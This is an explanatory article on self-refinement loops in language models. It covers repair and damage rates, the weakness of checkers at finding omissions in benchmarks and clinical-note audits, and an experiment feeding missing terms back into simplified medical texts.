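# Self-refinement loops in language models: checking and regenerating output, where it helps and where it fails

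## What a self-refinement loop is

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes by continuing the text it receives. In a self-refinement loop, the model writes a draft, something checks the draft for faults, and the model rewrites it using what the check found, once or several times. The checker can be the same model, another model, an ordinary program or a person. The loop changes the text the model reads before each rewrite, but not the model itself.

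People often run such loops by hand. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that about one in ten of the 159,134 queries in a collection of real ChatGPT conversations asked for some kind of revision. Software also runs these loops automatically, often with nobody comparing the two versions, which makes it important that the second is better than the first.

### One sentence, written three times

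*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the paper that gave the loop its usual form, works through a small task as an example for its models to imitate. The task is to write a sentence that uses the words *animal*, *catch*, *horse*, *lasso* and *ride*.

The draft reads "The horse catches the lasso and rides on it." The check is whether the sentence includes all the listed words and makes sense. It finds that the word *animal* is missing and that a horse cannot catch a lasso and ride on it. The model receives both faults as feedback and rewrites the sentence so that a cowboy catches a horse with a lasso and rides on it. A second check finds that the sentence now makes sense but *animal* is still missing. In the third version, the cowboy catches the horse with a lasso and rides it. The check finds no more faults, so the loop stops.

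The word *animal* is still not there. This slip in the worked example shows that a loop of this kind ends when a check finds no faults. Whether the text is then free of faults depends on how good the check was.

In symbols, let $x$ be the task, $M$ the model, $y_t$ the draft after $t$ revisions and $f_t$ the feedback on that draft. The sign $\|$ joins pieces of text end to end, and each $p$ is a prompt, a written instruction with a few examples:

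$$y_0 = M(p_{\text{draft}} \,\|\, x)$$

$$f_t = M(p_{\text{check}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{rewrite}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, f_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, f_t)$$

The same model writes the draft, gives feedback on it and rewrites it. When rewriting, the model sees every earlier draft and the feedback on it, which is meant to keep it from repeating mistakes. The loop ends after a set number of rounds (Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four) or when the feedback contains a signal to stop.

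Results can depend on how specific the feedback is. Madaan and colleagues asked for feedback that points to particular phrases and proposes a concrete change. When rewriting reviews to reverse their sentiment, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with such feedback, 31.2 with a general remark that something should improve, and 0 with no feedback. The scores differed much less on making programs faster, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 in the same order.

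### What Self-Refine found

Madaan and colleagues tried the loop on seven tasks. With GPT-4 the scores, in percent, moved as follows:

| Task | What the score counts | First draft | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | Preference of a model acting as judge | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Sentiment reversal | Preference of a model acting as judge | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Constrained generation | Coverage of the required words | 15.0 | 45.0 |
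| Code readability | Well-named variables | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Acronyms | Preference of a model acting as judge | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Code optimisation | Programs made faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Maths word problems | Problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The largest gain came on dialogue, where a judge chooses between two replies. Madaan and colleagues noticed that the loop's replies were generally more elaborate, and a judge may favor elaborate replies even when they are no better. But human readers of 100 dialogues also preferred the loop's reply in 54 cases and the other reply in 16, with the rest tied.

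Constrained generation is a harder version of the lasso task, in which the model must include 20 to 30 given words. The feedback lists the missing words, and the score measures how many are included. Averaged over three models, coverage rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and then 49.7 over three rounds. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the length of the list, because the model can miss more words on the first attempt, which leaves more for later passes to add.

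Mathematics scores hardly improved because the check rarely caught errors, and in 94 percent of cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failures from the mathematics and code-optimisation tasks. In only 6 percent of them was the feedback sound but badly applied by the model. In the rest, the feedback put the error in the wrong place or proposed a wrong fix.

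Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) later found, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, that models mostly lost accuracy when they revised their reasoning without help. They also found that the gain on missing concepts disappeared once the first prompt clearly asked for all of them. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the wider literature and found no fair demonstration that prompted models could correct themselves on general tasks.

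### Where the check gets its information

Part of the disagreement comes from setting side by side experiments in which the check had quite different things to go on.

In *intrinsic self-correction*, the model has only the task and its own draft, so it must find and fix any faults using the knowledge it had when it made them. In *guided refinement*, someone gives the model a list of specific faults, and it only has to fix them. An *outside check* adds information the model lacked while drafting, such as a test result, a retrieved document or a user's comment. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical overview, describes a typical programming case in which the model's code is run against tests and the model revises it using the results and its own explanation of the code.

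Lee and colleagues measured intrinsic self-correction and guided refinement on the same 1,000 problems, ranging from bar-exam essays to mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and a separate model marks which items an answer meets. Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 31 percent and gained 1.8 points over five turns, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When the researchers told models which items they had missed, most of the large ones passed 90 percent by the fifth turn. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4 percent, a rise of 79.7 points. These models, which were among the leading ones in 2025, could evidently fix their answers when told what was missing, but could not identify what to fix on their own.

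In the guided setting, the model receives the same items on which the evaluator then scores it, so 98.4 shows what a model can do with a perfect list of its faults. It doesn't predict the score of a loop in which the model has to write its own list. The flat intrinsic score also isn't evidence against a loop that runs tests.

When outside feedback improves a model's output, the gain may come from the new information, so it does not necessarily show that the model can recognise its own mistakes, as Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. An experiment on speech transcripts in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) suggests how much the source of information can matter. A model that saw only the text introduced errors into 31.9, 16.3 and 12.8 percent of the error-free drafts in three collections, compared with 2.6,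 1.0 and 2.3 percent when it had the audio. One text-only correction changed "loss of hair", which was right, to "loss of hearing". In this experiment, the model with audio mainly left more of the text unchanged, and it fixed slightly fewer errors than the text-only model.

### Four outcomes and two rates

Score an answer as right or wrong before the revision, score it again afterwards by the same rule, and one of four things has happened. A wrong answer became right, a right answer became wrong, or the answer stayed right, or it stayed wrong. Two rates follow:

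- The *repair rate* is the share of wrong answers that the revision makes right.
- The *damage rate* is the share of right answers that the revision makes wrong.

Both are needed, because the change in accuracy gives only the difference between them. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted the outcomes of intrinsic self-correction for 29 openly available models. Two useful cases to compare are a small Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a larger Llama model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

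| | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 381 | 122 |
| Right to wrong | 44 | 159 |
| Both right | 186 | 2,762 |
| Both wrong | 708 | 227 |
| Repair rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Damage rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The repair rates are equal, and the larger model did proportionally far less damage. It still lost accuracy, because 89 percent of its first answers were right and it had few errors to repair and many good answers to spoil. The small model started at 17 percent. If $a$ is the accuracy before revision, $r$ the repair rate and $d$ the damage rate, then

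$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,r - a\,d$$

This is an accounting identity, so it holds exactly. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) uses it to show that if a model is right 75 percent of the time, the repair rate must be more than three times the damage rate for revision to improve accuracy. At 95 percent, it must be more than nineteen times as high. A loop that helped a weak model in 2023 can therefore hurt a strong one in 2026, even if it is no worse at repair.

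The rates are specific to a model, a task and a check, and they don't generalize well. When Stav and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 revise its answers to a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, accuracy fell from 35.0 to 34.5 percent. Revision changed 12.75 percent of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25 percent from right to wrong. The same model then worked on logical formulas, where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause, and anyone can check a proposed solution by substituting the values. On this task, revision changed 17.9 percent of all answers from wrong to right and none from right to wrong.

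A low damage rate can also make a bad check look better than it is. In an experiment reported in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own work wrongly rejected 18 correct answers. Damage stayed low because the revision step gave the same answer again in 15 of those cases. In the other three, it changed the answer to a wrong one.

### Stopping with the correct answer in hand

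Some experiments use the correct answer, known as an *oracle label*, to decide when the loop should stop. The loop ends if the current answer matches the label, and otherwise the model tries again. This fixes the damage rate at zero because the model never revises a correct answer, so accuracy cannot fall.

If a loop uses the correct label to decide when to retry, accuracy can rise without the model correcting anything. A program that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time. If it picks again whenever the label shows that its answer is wrong, it will be right about 96 percent of the time after up to ten repeat picks. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the general case, in which accuracy approaches 100 percent with a perfect verifier.

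Real results show the same effect on a smaller scale. Reitich reworked Huang and colleagues' published figures for GPT-4 on 200 school mathematics problems. The model first got 191 right, then 183 after a round of unaided revision. When it revised only the answers labelled wrong, it got 195 right. No right answer could change in that run, so it made exactly four repairs. The unaided revision turned at least eight right answers wrong, and perhaps as many as seventeen. In Self-Refine's mathematics results, GPT-3.5 similarly stayed at 64.1 percent with its own feedback and rose to 68.9 percent when labels were used to select the answers to revise.

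A loop can also stop when a program passes its tests. The objection is weaker here if the tests will also be available in real use, because they are then an outside check. A benchmark's answer key is never available in real use, since anyone who had it would not need the model.

### Omission and commission

The first lasso sentence had two faults. The horse that catches a lasso is a fault of *commission*, something wrong in the draft that a checker can point to. The missing word *animal* is a fault of *omission*, content that the source or the task calls for and the draft lacks. A checker can't find an omission by rereading the draft alone, however carefully. It has to go through the source or the task and check that the draft includes each thing they call for.

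In *When Self-Verification Hurts*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) built this difference into a system that answers questions about company filings. When the system flags a possible omission, it inspects the source passage and may only add to the draft. When it flags a possible wrong figure or faulty calculation, it usually starts from that part of the draft, compares it with the evidence, and may only replace that part. One of their examples shows why a single kind of check is not enough. A draft gives two figures from a filing but attaches each to the wrong accounting concept. A check for whether both figures occur in the filing will pass this draft, because it catches missing figures but not swapped ones.

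Omissions also make it hard to call an answer simply right or wrong, since a text of any length usually contains some of what it should and lacks the rest. Guo and colleagues therefore list the facts that a complete answer must state and apply the two rates to those facts. An ordinary instruction to check and revise recovered 8.1 percent of the missed facts and damaged 6.7 percent of those already correct. At those rates, their break-even formula implies that revising helps only if the draft misses more than about 45 percent of the facts it should contain. Their own system did much better, recovering 14.6 percent and damaging 2.1 percent, though it still left out most of the missed facts.

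A model has what it needs to find an omission unaided when the missing content is in the prompt, for example in a word list or source document. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of feedback methods, points out that internal feedback cannot identify what is missing when the gap in the draft comes from a gap in the model's own knowledge.

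## Finding what a text has left out

To find an omission, a checker has to work out what the draft should contain and then decide whether it is there, and either step can fail. The checker can miss a real gap. It can also report something as missing when the draft states it in other words, and in a loop the model then receives an instruction to add what is already there.

### How much simplification loses

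Text simplification, the rewriting of technical text for lay readers, gives an idea of how common omissions are. In *InfoLossQA*, Trienes, Joseph and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simplify 104 abstracts of medical trials. For each abstract, two annotators trained in linguistics separately wrote a question and answer for each loss of information they thought might matter to a patient. They wrote 1,000 pairs, nearly ten per abstract.

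Of the losses, 74.1 percent were oversimplifications, in which the text still mentions the subject but too vaguely, and 25.9 percent were deletions, in which the information disappears. In one trial, an exercise improved the function of the inner lining of an artery in the arm, but GPT-4 wrote that it improved "arm function". A detector that looks only for a mention of the topic would miss this loss. The methods sections of the abstracts accounted for 41.7 percent of the questions and the conclusions for 3.5 percent.

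The annotators agreed moderately well about which source sentences had something left out, but they seldom marked the same words. What counts as an omission depends partly on the reader, so a detector's output can differ from one annotator's list without being wrong.

### One source, several detectors

Here is an invented source of four sentences:

> The trial enrolled 120 adults with hypertension. Half took amlodipine and half took a placebo for twelve weeks. Systolic pressure fell by 9 mmHg more on amlodipine. Six patients on amlodipine stopped treatment because of ankle swelling.

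And here is a simplification of it:

> The study included 120 adults with high blood pressure. Half of them took a drug called amlodipine for 12 weeks, and the other half took a dummy pill. The drug lowered blood pressure more than the dummy pill did.

The simplification has deleted the side effect and turned a difference of 9 mmHg into "more".

The simplest detector is a *word count*. It can expose a draft that breaks off early or skips a whole section, but it can't identify what is missing. Plain language also often takes more words, which can hide an omission. Here the source has 37 words and the simplification 39, so a length check finds nothing wrong. The abstracts that Trienes and colleagues used averaged 312 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and the simplified versions 271, a drop of 13 percent that reveals little about the losses the annotators found.

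A *set difference* works on terms. A program extracts the names, numbers and technical terms from both texts and subtracts one set from the other:

$$\text{missing} = E(\text{source}) \setminus E(\text{draft})$$

With exact matching, the example yields seven missing terms: hypertension, placebo, twelve weeks, systolic pressure, 9 mmHg, six patients and ankle swelling. The first three are false reports, because the draft calls hypertension "high blood pressure", calls the placebo a "dummy pill" and gives the twelve weeks in figures. A program can convert numbers, and a medical dictionary can link hypertension to high blood pressure, but someone has to provide for each paraphrase. If the model receives the uncorrected list as feedback, it may well restore the jargon that the simplification was meant to remove. The experiment on health texts in the next section carries this risk, since it asks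 a model to put missing content back.

Set difference can also miss omissions and reversed findings. A general-purpose entity recogniser, which looks for people, places, dates and quantities, may never extract "ankle swelling", so a draft that omitted it could pass the check. And if the draft said the dummy pill lowered blood pressure more than the drug did, set difference would not catch the error, because the terms would be the same.

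A detector can tolerate more paraphrase by comparing *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent words so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, 2025) describes EmbedKDECheck, which uses embeddings to check French medical summaries. It gets them from a small model that combines two older techniques, FastText and Word2Vec, and passes them to anomaly-detection models that pick out likely omissions. It needs only the source and the summary, not access to the model that wrote the summary, and it runs on modest hardware. Oukelmoun and colleagues built a French dataset, which medical experts validated, and report that EmbedKDECheck performed satisfactorily on it in a comparison with three detectors that use GPT models. A known weakness of this kind of embedding is that words that appear in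 similar contexts, such as "left" and "right", can get similar numbers even when swapping them would change the meaning.

A *question-based* detector writes questions that can be answered from the source, then tries to answer them from the draft. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) builds one from language-model calls. A model writes questions from both texts, drops the irrelevant ones, answers the rest from each text separately and compares the answers. In the example, "What condition did the adults have?" gives "hypertension" from one text and "high blood pressure" from the other, which a competent model should treat as the same answer. "Why did some patients stop treatment?" can be answered only from the source. The detector can miss an omission if its questions are too general. Both texts give a satisfactory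 answer to "What did the drug do to blood pressure?", so the detector finds the missing figure only if it also asks "By how much?"

An *entailment* detector breaks the source into short claims and tests whether the draft entails each one, meaning that the claim must be true if the draft is. It should recognise the hypertension claim as covered and report the ankle swelling and the 9 mmHg as missing. It can also be too strict. The draft gives the twelve weeks only for the drug, so it doesn't strictly entail that patients took the placebo for twelve weeks, although few readers would notice anything missing.

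Dejl and colleagues also built an entailment detector, which compares claims in pairs. If the draft has $m$ claims and the source has $n$, the number of comparisons is

$$2mn + n(n-1)$$

A draft with 20 claims and a source with 40 require 3,160 comparisons between claims. These comparisons show which claims contain others. If the draft lacks both "some patients stopped treatment" and "six patients stopped treatment because of ankle swelling", adding the longer claim also covers the shorter one. A loop can use this to send back the shortest list of claims that would fill all the gaps.

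A *checklist* sets out in advance what a text of this type must contain. RefineBench includes one for each of its problems. A checklist for trial summaries might require the number of participants, the treatment, the size of the effect and any side effects. It would catch both real losses in the example without flagging hypertension. But it misses anything its author didn't foresee, and a lenient checker may accept "more" as the size of an effect.

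The remaining option is to ask a model directly what the draft leaves out. This takes one call and no other tools, and it can in principle catch any kind of omission. However, the model needs both texts in full, and it may not notice when it has only part of them. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a record justified concluding that something was absent, or whether the answer should stay unknown. Models often treated partial records, such as a sample or a set of top search results, as if they were complete. Changing the prompt mostly replaced unjustified claims of absence with unnecessary "unknown" answers.

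### Which detector did best

Dejl and colleagues compared three of these methods on questions whose background texts contradict one another, where a complete answer has to mention both sides. They checked 50 outputs of each detector by hand. Asking outright gave a fully correct list of covered and missing facts in 88 percent of cases, the question-based detector in 66 percent and the entailment detector in 48 percent. Dejl and colleagues suggest that the entailment detector did badly because it judged claims without the surrounding text.

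Asking outright was less dependable in other ways. Its quality depended more on which model ran it. On an automatic score from 0 to 1, the standard deviation across five models was 0.044, compared with 0.009 for the question-based detector. On a second collection with longer texts, a large language model asked outright sometimes made the hypertension error too, failing to match equivalent statements that the answer and the source worded differently.

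Dejl and colleagues then used the two better detectors to score answers to ordinary questions from Reddit. The most complete model covered 71 percent of the relevant facts when scored by the question-based detector and 83 percent when scored by the detector that asks a model outright. The first detector's questions were more detailed, which probably explains its lower figure. A coverage score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which detector produced it.

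An older comparison, using models from 2023, had less clear-cut results. Trienes and colleagues had GPT-4 look for lost information directly and also tried an entailment pipeline. The simplified text already answered only 8.5 percent of GPT-4's questions, compared with 25.5 percent of the pipeline's. But the pipeline recovered more of the annotators' questions at least in part (42.9 percent against 31.5), helped by generating 16.5 questions per abstract.

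### Missing lines in plain view

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models have particular trouble noticing what is missing from a text. It removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, sequences of numbers and GitHub code changes, then gave 14 models both the original and the shortened version and asked which lines were missing. The benchmark has 4,302 of these tasks, averaging about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). A short program that compares the two versions line by line would solve them all.

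The score is F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of reported lines that really are missing, with recall $R$, the share of missing lines that the model reports:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A model that copied out the whole original would have perfect recall but very poor precision. Gemini-2.5-flash with extended reasoning had the best average score, 71.2 percent, and Claude-3.7-Sonnet had the best score on code changes, 40.0 percent. Reasoning raised scores by 7.9 percent on average but used about 8,000 extra tokens per task, which is more than the task itself contains.

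Models found insertions far more easily than omissions. Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into poems and code at the same rate, and the three models they tested scored about 99.5 percent on the poems and at least 86.2 percent on the code. Scores dropped by 56.9 percent on average when the models had to find omissions. The comparison isn't quite even, because a line from *Harry Potter* looks out of place in a code file, while a missing line leaves nothing unusual to notice.

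Scores also fell when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues think this is because heavy deletion leaves long runs of missing lines, which a model can copy out without interruption, whereas scattered gaps interrupt it repeatedly. Part of the effect may be arithmetic, since the same number of false reports lowers precision more when there are fewer missing lines to find. Either way, the later drafts in a refinement loop would be the hardest to check, because they have only a few gaps left.

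### The attention explanation

Fu and colleagues propose a cause in the way most language models work. A transformer, the usual design, reads each position in a text by drawing on other positions, a process called attention. Position $i$ has a query $q_i$, every position $j$ that it can draw on has a key $k_j$, and both are lists of $d$ numbers. The closer the match, the more weight position $j$ receives:

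$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

Attention can find an inserted line by its keys, but it has nothing to attend to where a line was deleted, because the shortened text contains no keys for that line.

To test this, they marked each gap with either the words "missing line" in angle brackets or a row of ten underlines. Averaged over three models and both markers, scores rose by 35.7 percent in relative terms, or about 16 points. With the "missing line" marker, Claude-3.7-Sonnet rose from 66.9 to 83.3 and GPT-4.1-mini from 35.5 to 52.1.

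The result fits the explanation, but it would fit others too. A marker gives attention a target, but it also shows the model where every gap is. The model then only has to look up which line belongs at each marked spot instead of lining up the two versions, and that would help whatever the cause of the difficulty. Even with the worded marker, the best score on code was 64.9, so something else must make code hard. Fu and colleagues call the explanation an initial hypothesis.

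Later scores suggest that the difficulty with poems and numbers was not permanent. *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues, 2026) reran the benchmark with Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, while testing whether software agents can reproduce published evaluations.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
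| Gemini-2.5-flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, 2026 rerun | 98.6 | 100.0 | 44.7 | 81.1 |

Some of the improvement came from how the run was organised. The first attempt scored 71.3 percent over all tasks pooled. After the work was divided into chunks of 80 rows and the chunks that failed automatic checks were repeated, the score was 96.1 percent. Code changes remained hard because the model listed too many lines. It found 99.9 percent of the missing lines, but it listed 13.1 lines per task when only 3.8 were missing, so its precision was 28.8 percent. Newer models may do better still. The top places on the leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still belong to models from 2025.

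### Missing facts in clinical notes

AbsenceBench removes exact lines and shows the model both versions. Checking a summary is usually harder, because the summary rewords the source and may leave things out on purpose. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied this problem in medicine, where AI scribes draft a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation. In three published audits, omissions made up 54 to 86.3 percent of the scribes' errors. The usual automatic safeguard is a *judge*, a second model that reads the transcript and the note and reports problems.

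To test judges, Fox and colleagues needed notes with known gaps. They first audited 98 notes that clinicians had written for public collections of consultations, and every one differed materially from its transcript. So they listed facts from each transcript and corrected the notes to match. Then they made a flawed copy of each corrected note by removing, adding or altering one fact. Removal was difficult because the same fact can appear in several places in a note, and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed verification. The finished benchmark has 500 pairs, and the main results use 495 of them, 293 with an omission and 202 with added or altered content.

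They tested eight judge designs, which combined three choices: whether to check accuracy alone or completeness as well, whether to answer yes or no or give a score out of ten, and whether to ask once or eight times. The first measure is how often a judge rates the flawed note below its clean version, counting a tie as half, so random guessing would score 0.5. The designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

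In real use there is no intact version of the note to compare against, so Fox and colleagues also counted how often each judge flagged a note on its own. The best yes-or-no design flagged 42.3 percent of the notes with an omission, but also 32.1 percent of the clean ones. The best design that used scores flagged 8.3 percent and 6.5 percent, respectively. A judge from the Gemini family did better, flagging about a fifth of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6 percent of the clean ones. It was still far better at detecting added content than omissions.

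Doctors may not share this imbalance. In an earlier study, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of planted omissions and a similar share of factual errors, though the task was different.

### Remedies that failed

Fox and colleagues tried five kinds of remedy. Three were already built into the eight designs: asking about completeness, asking for a score, and asking eight times. Each of these raised the paired measure by only 0.04 to 0.05 on average, and even together they produced nothing usable on single notes.

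The fourth was the wording of the judge's instructions. A judge from their own commercial system had an instruction that omissions are not errors. Deleting it did not improve the paired measure, which moved from 0.518 to 0.505. An explicit instruction to report omissions raised the measure to 0.556, and the judge then flagged 25.6 percent of the notes with omissions and 12.1 percent of the clean ones.

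The fifth was GEPA, an optimiser that repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to the mistakes the prompt produces. Its rewrite of the best judge scored only 0.004 higher than the original on consultations GEPA had not worked with, a difference well within the noise.

Fox and colleagues argue that an omission leaves no text to point to, so a judge asked whether anything is missing has nothing to check.

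### Listing first, then checking

Listing the facts before checking the note did help. In Fox and colleagues' pipeline, a model lists the important facts from the transcript without reading the note. A second step removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity. The judge then checks whether the note contains each fact. Deciding that the note doesn't mention a penicillin allergy is much easier than thinking of the allergy in the first place.

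They used 151 pairs set aside for this test to measure how much the list and the individual questions each helped. The plain judge scored 0.570 on omissions. It scored 0.634 when its prompt included the pipeline's list but it still gave a single overall score. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate present-or-absent verdict for each fact, scored 0.786. The list therefore accounts for about a third of the gain and the separate verdicts for the rest. Extra reasoning raised the plain judge's score to 0.670, or to 0.699 when combined with the list, so more computation explains only part of the difference.

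How the verdicts were combined also mattered. A note has about 38 facts to check, so one missing fact barely changes the average. Clean notes had 95.3 percent coverage, and notes with an omission had 92.9 percent. Fox and colleagues got better results by flagging any note that lacked a critical fact. This rule caught 20.6 percent of the notes with omissions, compared with 7.6 percent for a threshold on the average, when each method flagged 2.1 percent of clean notes.

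The optimiser had meanwhile arrived at the same idea. One of its prompts told the judge to list the transcript's facts and then look for each in the note. It was of little use under the original settings, which allowed no extended reasoning, but it worked once the judge had room to carry out the instruction. On the full set, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Paired score, omissions | Paired score, added or altered content | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
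|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best scoring judge of the eight | 0.634 | 0.939 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best yes-or-no judge of the eight | 0.591 | 0.869 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Unfiltered fact list | 0.809 | 0.712 | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Pipeline, any critical fact absent | 0.795 | 0.661 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check in one call | 0.670 | 0.978 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Without the filtering step, the list held about 62 facts per consultation, more than any sensible note records, so almost every clean note failed the check. In a loop, each fact flagged as missing would become a request to add something. The pipeline also did poorly on added or altered content, because an invented fact doesn't reduce coverage of the real ones, so it needs a separate accuracy check. The single call costs about a tenth as much, 4.6 cents a note compared with 45, but it returns only a score, while the pipeline identifies the missing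 fact, which a rewriting model would need.

These results also help to explain why asking the model directly worked so well for Dejl and colleagues. Their prompt asked it to list the covered and the missing facts rather than judge the whole answer, which is closer to Fox and colleagues' single call than to their eight judges. Their task was easier too, since the missing content was often one side of a contradiction that the background texts stated openly. G-Eval, one of the three detectors that Oukelmoun and colleagues compared with EmbedKDECheck, now looks like a less demanding baseline. A G-Eval judge scored only 0.568 on omissions in Fox and colleagues' tests.

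### How far the clinical result carries

The pipeline may have had an advantage, because it lists facts from the transcript, as did the procedure that produced the benchmark. Fox and colleagues reply that the unfiltered list, which used its own prompts, did about as well on the paired measure. They also gave a physician ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without revealing which verdict was which, and the physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten. But the physician was a co-author, and the authors' company sells evaluation software. No independent clinician has yet confirmed that the benchmark's omissions matter in practice.

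None of the usable methods reliably caught one kind of omission. In 57 pairs, the main statement of a fact was missing but the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, usually under another heading. The pipeline's rule flagged none of these notes and the single call flagged four. A doctor who reads only the examination section would not find a result that appears only under another heading, though arguably nothing is missing from the note as a whole. Fox and colleagues suggest checking coverage section by section.

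They also ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7 percent of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4 percent of those in which a review panel had found no fault. The single call flagged 85.1 percent and 44.2 percent of the same two groups. Real notes leave out more than the repaired ones, so a threshold set on clean examples flags far too many of them. With a new threshold, the single call caught 32.2 percent of the notes with a verified omission, with a false alarm rate of 5.2 percent. The pipeline was not adjusted in this way. It flagged 45 notes with a verified omission and, according to a rough word-matching test, named the missing fact that the panel had found in 34 of them.

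## Putting missing content back: an experiment on health texts

Once a detector has listed what a draft lacks, the obvious next step is to give the model the list and ask for a new version. Nandiraju, Leroy and colleagues (2025) tried this on medical articles in *Automated Feedback Loops to Protect Text Simplification with Generative AI*. They compared long lists with short ones, and items chosen by a model with items chosen at random. They concluded that sending back every missing term works best and that the model chose terms no better than chance, but their scores support only a weaker claim.

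### Fifty texts and two lists

The researchers had 663 rheumatology texts from the British Medical Journal that they had previously found to be very hard for lay readers. They picked 50 at random and had gpt-4-0613, a 2023 version of GPT-4, simplify each one. They then made two lists of missing items for each text.

One list contains words. A program drops very common words such as "the", reduces the others to their stems so that "swelling" and "swelled" count as the same word, and counts each stem in both texts. If $f(w,T)$ is the number of times the word $w$ occurs in the text $T$, the list is

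$$W_{\text{missing}} = \{\, w \in W_{\text{original}} : f(w, T_{\text{original}}) \ge 2 \ \text{and}\ f(w, T_{\text{simplified}}) < 2 \,\}$$

A word therefore counts as missing if the original uses it at least twice and the simplified text uses it at most once. This rule can flag words that are still present and fail to detect content that was lost. In the invented blood-pressure trial used earlier, apart from very common words, the source repeats only "half", "took" and "amlodipine". The simplification uses "amlodipine" once, so the rule wrongly lists it as missing. The rule fails to detect both real losses, the ankle swelling and the 9 mmHg, because the source mentions each only once.

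The other list contains biomedical terms, which the researchers call entities. A program called scispaCy extracts the terms from both texts, and the same kind of set difference as before gives the missing ones. This list can include side effects and other details that the source mentions only once, but a paraphrased term can still wrongly appear on it.

The rewrite prompt supplies the original text, the simplified text and the list of missing items. The model has to start from the simplified text and work the items in naturally and in their proper context, while keeping the language simple and the text flowing. It also has to stay as close as possible to the original meaning and add nothing that the original lacks. The model can use the original to identify what a bare term on the list refers to, but it cannot always follow every instruction at once. If "hypertension" is on the list, for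 example, the model has to bring back a word that the simplification deliberately replaced.

Nandiraju and colleagues compared five ways of filling in the list:

- **All entities:** every missing entity.
- **All words:** every missing word.
- **Top three:** the three missing entities that gpt-4-0613 ranked as most important to the text.
- **Three random:** three missing entities picked at random.
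- **Many random:** randomly picked missing entities, as many as there were missing words.

### The scores

They scored each new version by its similarity to the original text, in two ways. For *cosine similarity*, a small embedding model turns each text into a list of 384 numbers. The score treats the two lists as arrows from the same point and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical texts. *ROUGE-1* measures how many single words the texts share. With $U_o$ and $U_s$ as the sets of words in the original and the simplified text, the definition that Nandiraju and colleagues give works out as

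$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{2\,|U_o \cap U_s|}{|U_o| + |U_s|}$$

They also had BART, an older summarisation model, summarise the original and the new versions, and compared the summaries in the same two ways. They reasoned that a summary contains the core of a text, so this would show whether the core had survived. The averages over the 50 texts were:

| Items sent back | Full text, cosine | Full text, ROUGE-1 | Summaries, cosine | Summaries, ROUGE-1 |
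|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8471 | 0.5063 | 0.7583 | 0.3528 |
| All entities | 0.9162 | 0.6555 | 0.7609 | 0.3908 |
| All words | 0.8990 | 0.6243 | 0.8058 | 0.4213 |
| Top three | 0.8758 | 0.5364 | 0.7632 | 0.3844 |
| Three random | 0.8632 | 0.5454 | 0.7742 | 0.3758 |
| Many random | 0.8967 | 0.6051 | 0.7848 | 0.4066 |

Every kind of list raised every score. Sending back all the entities worked best on full texts, raising cosine similarity by 0.069 and ROUGE-1 by 0.149, while sending back all the words worked best on summaries.

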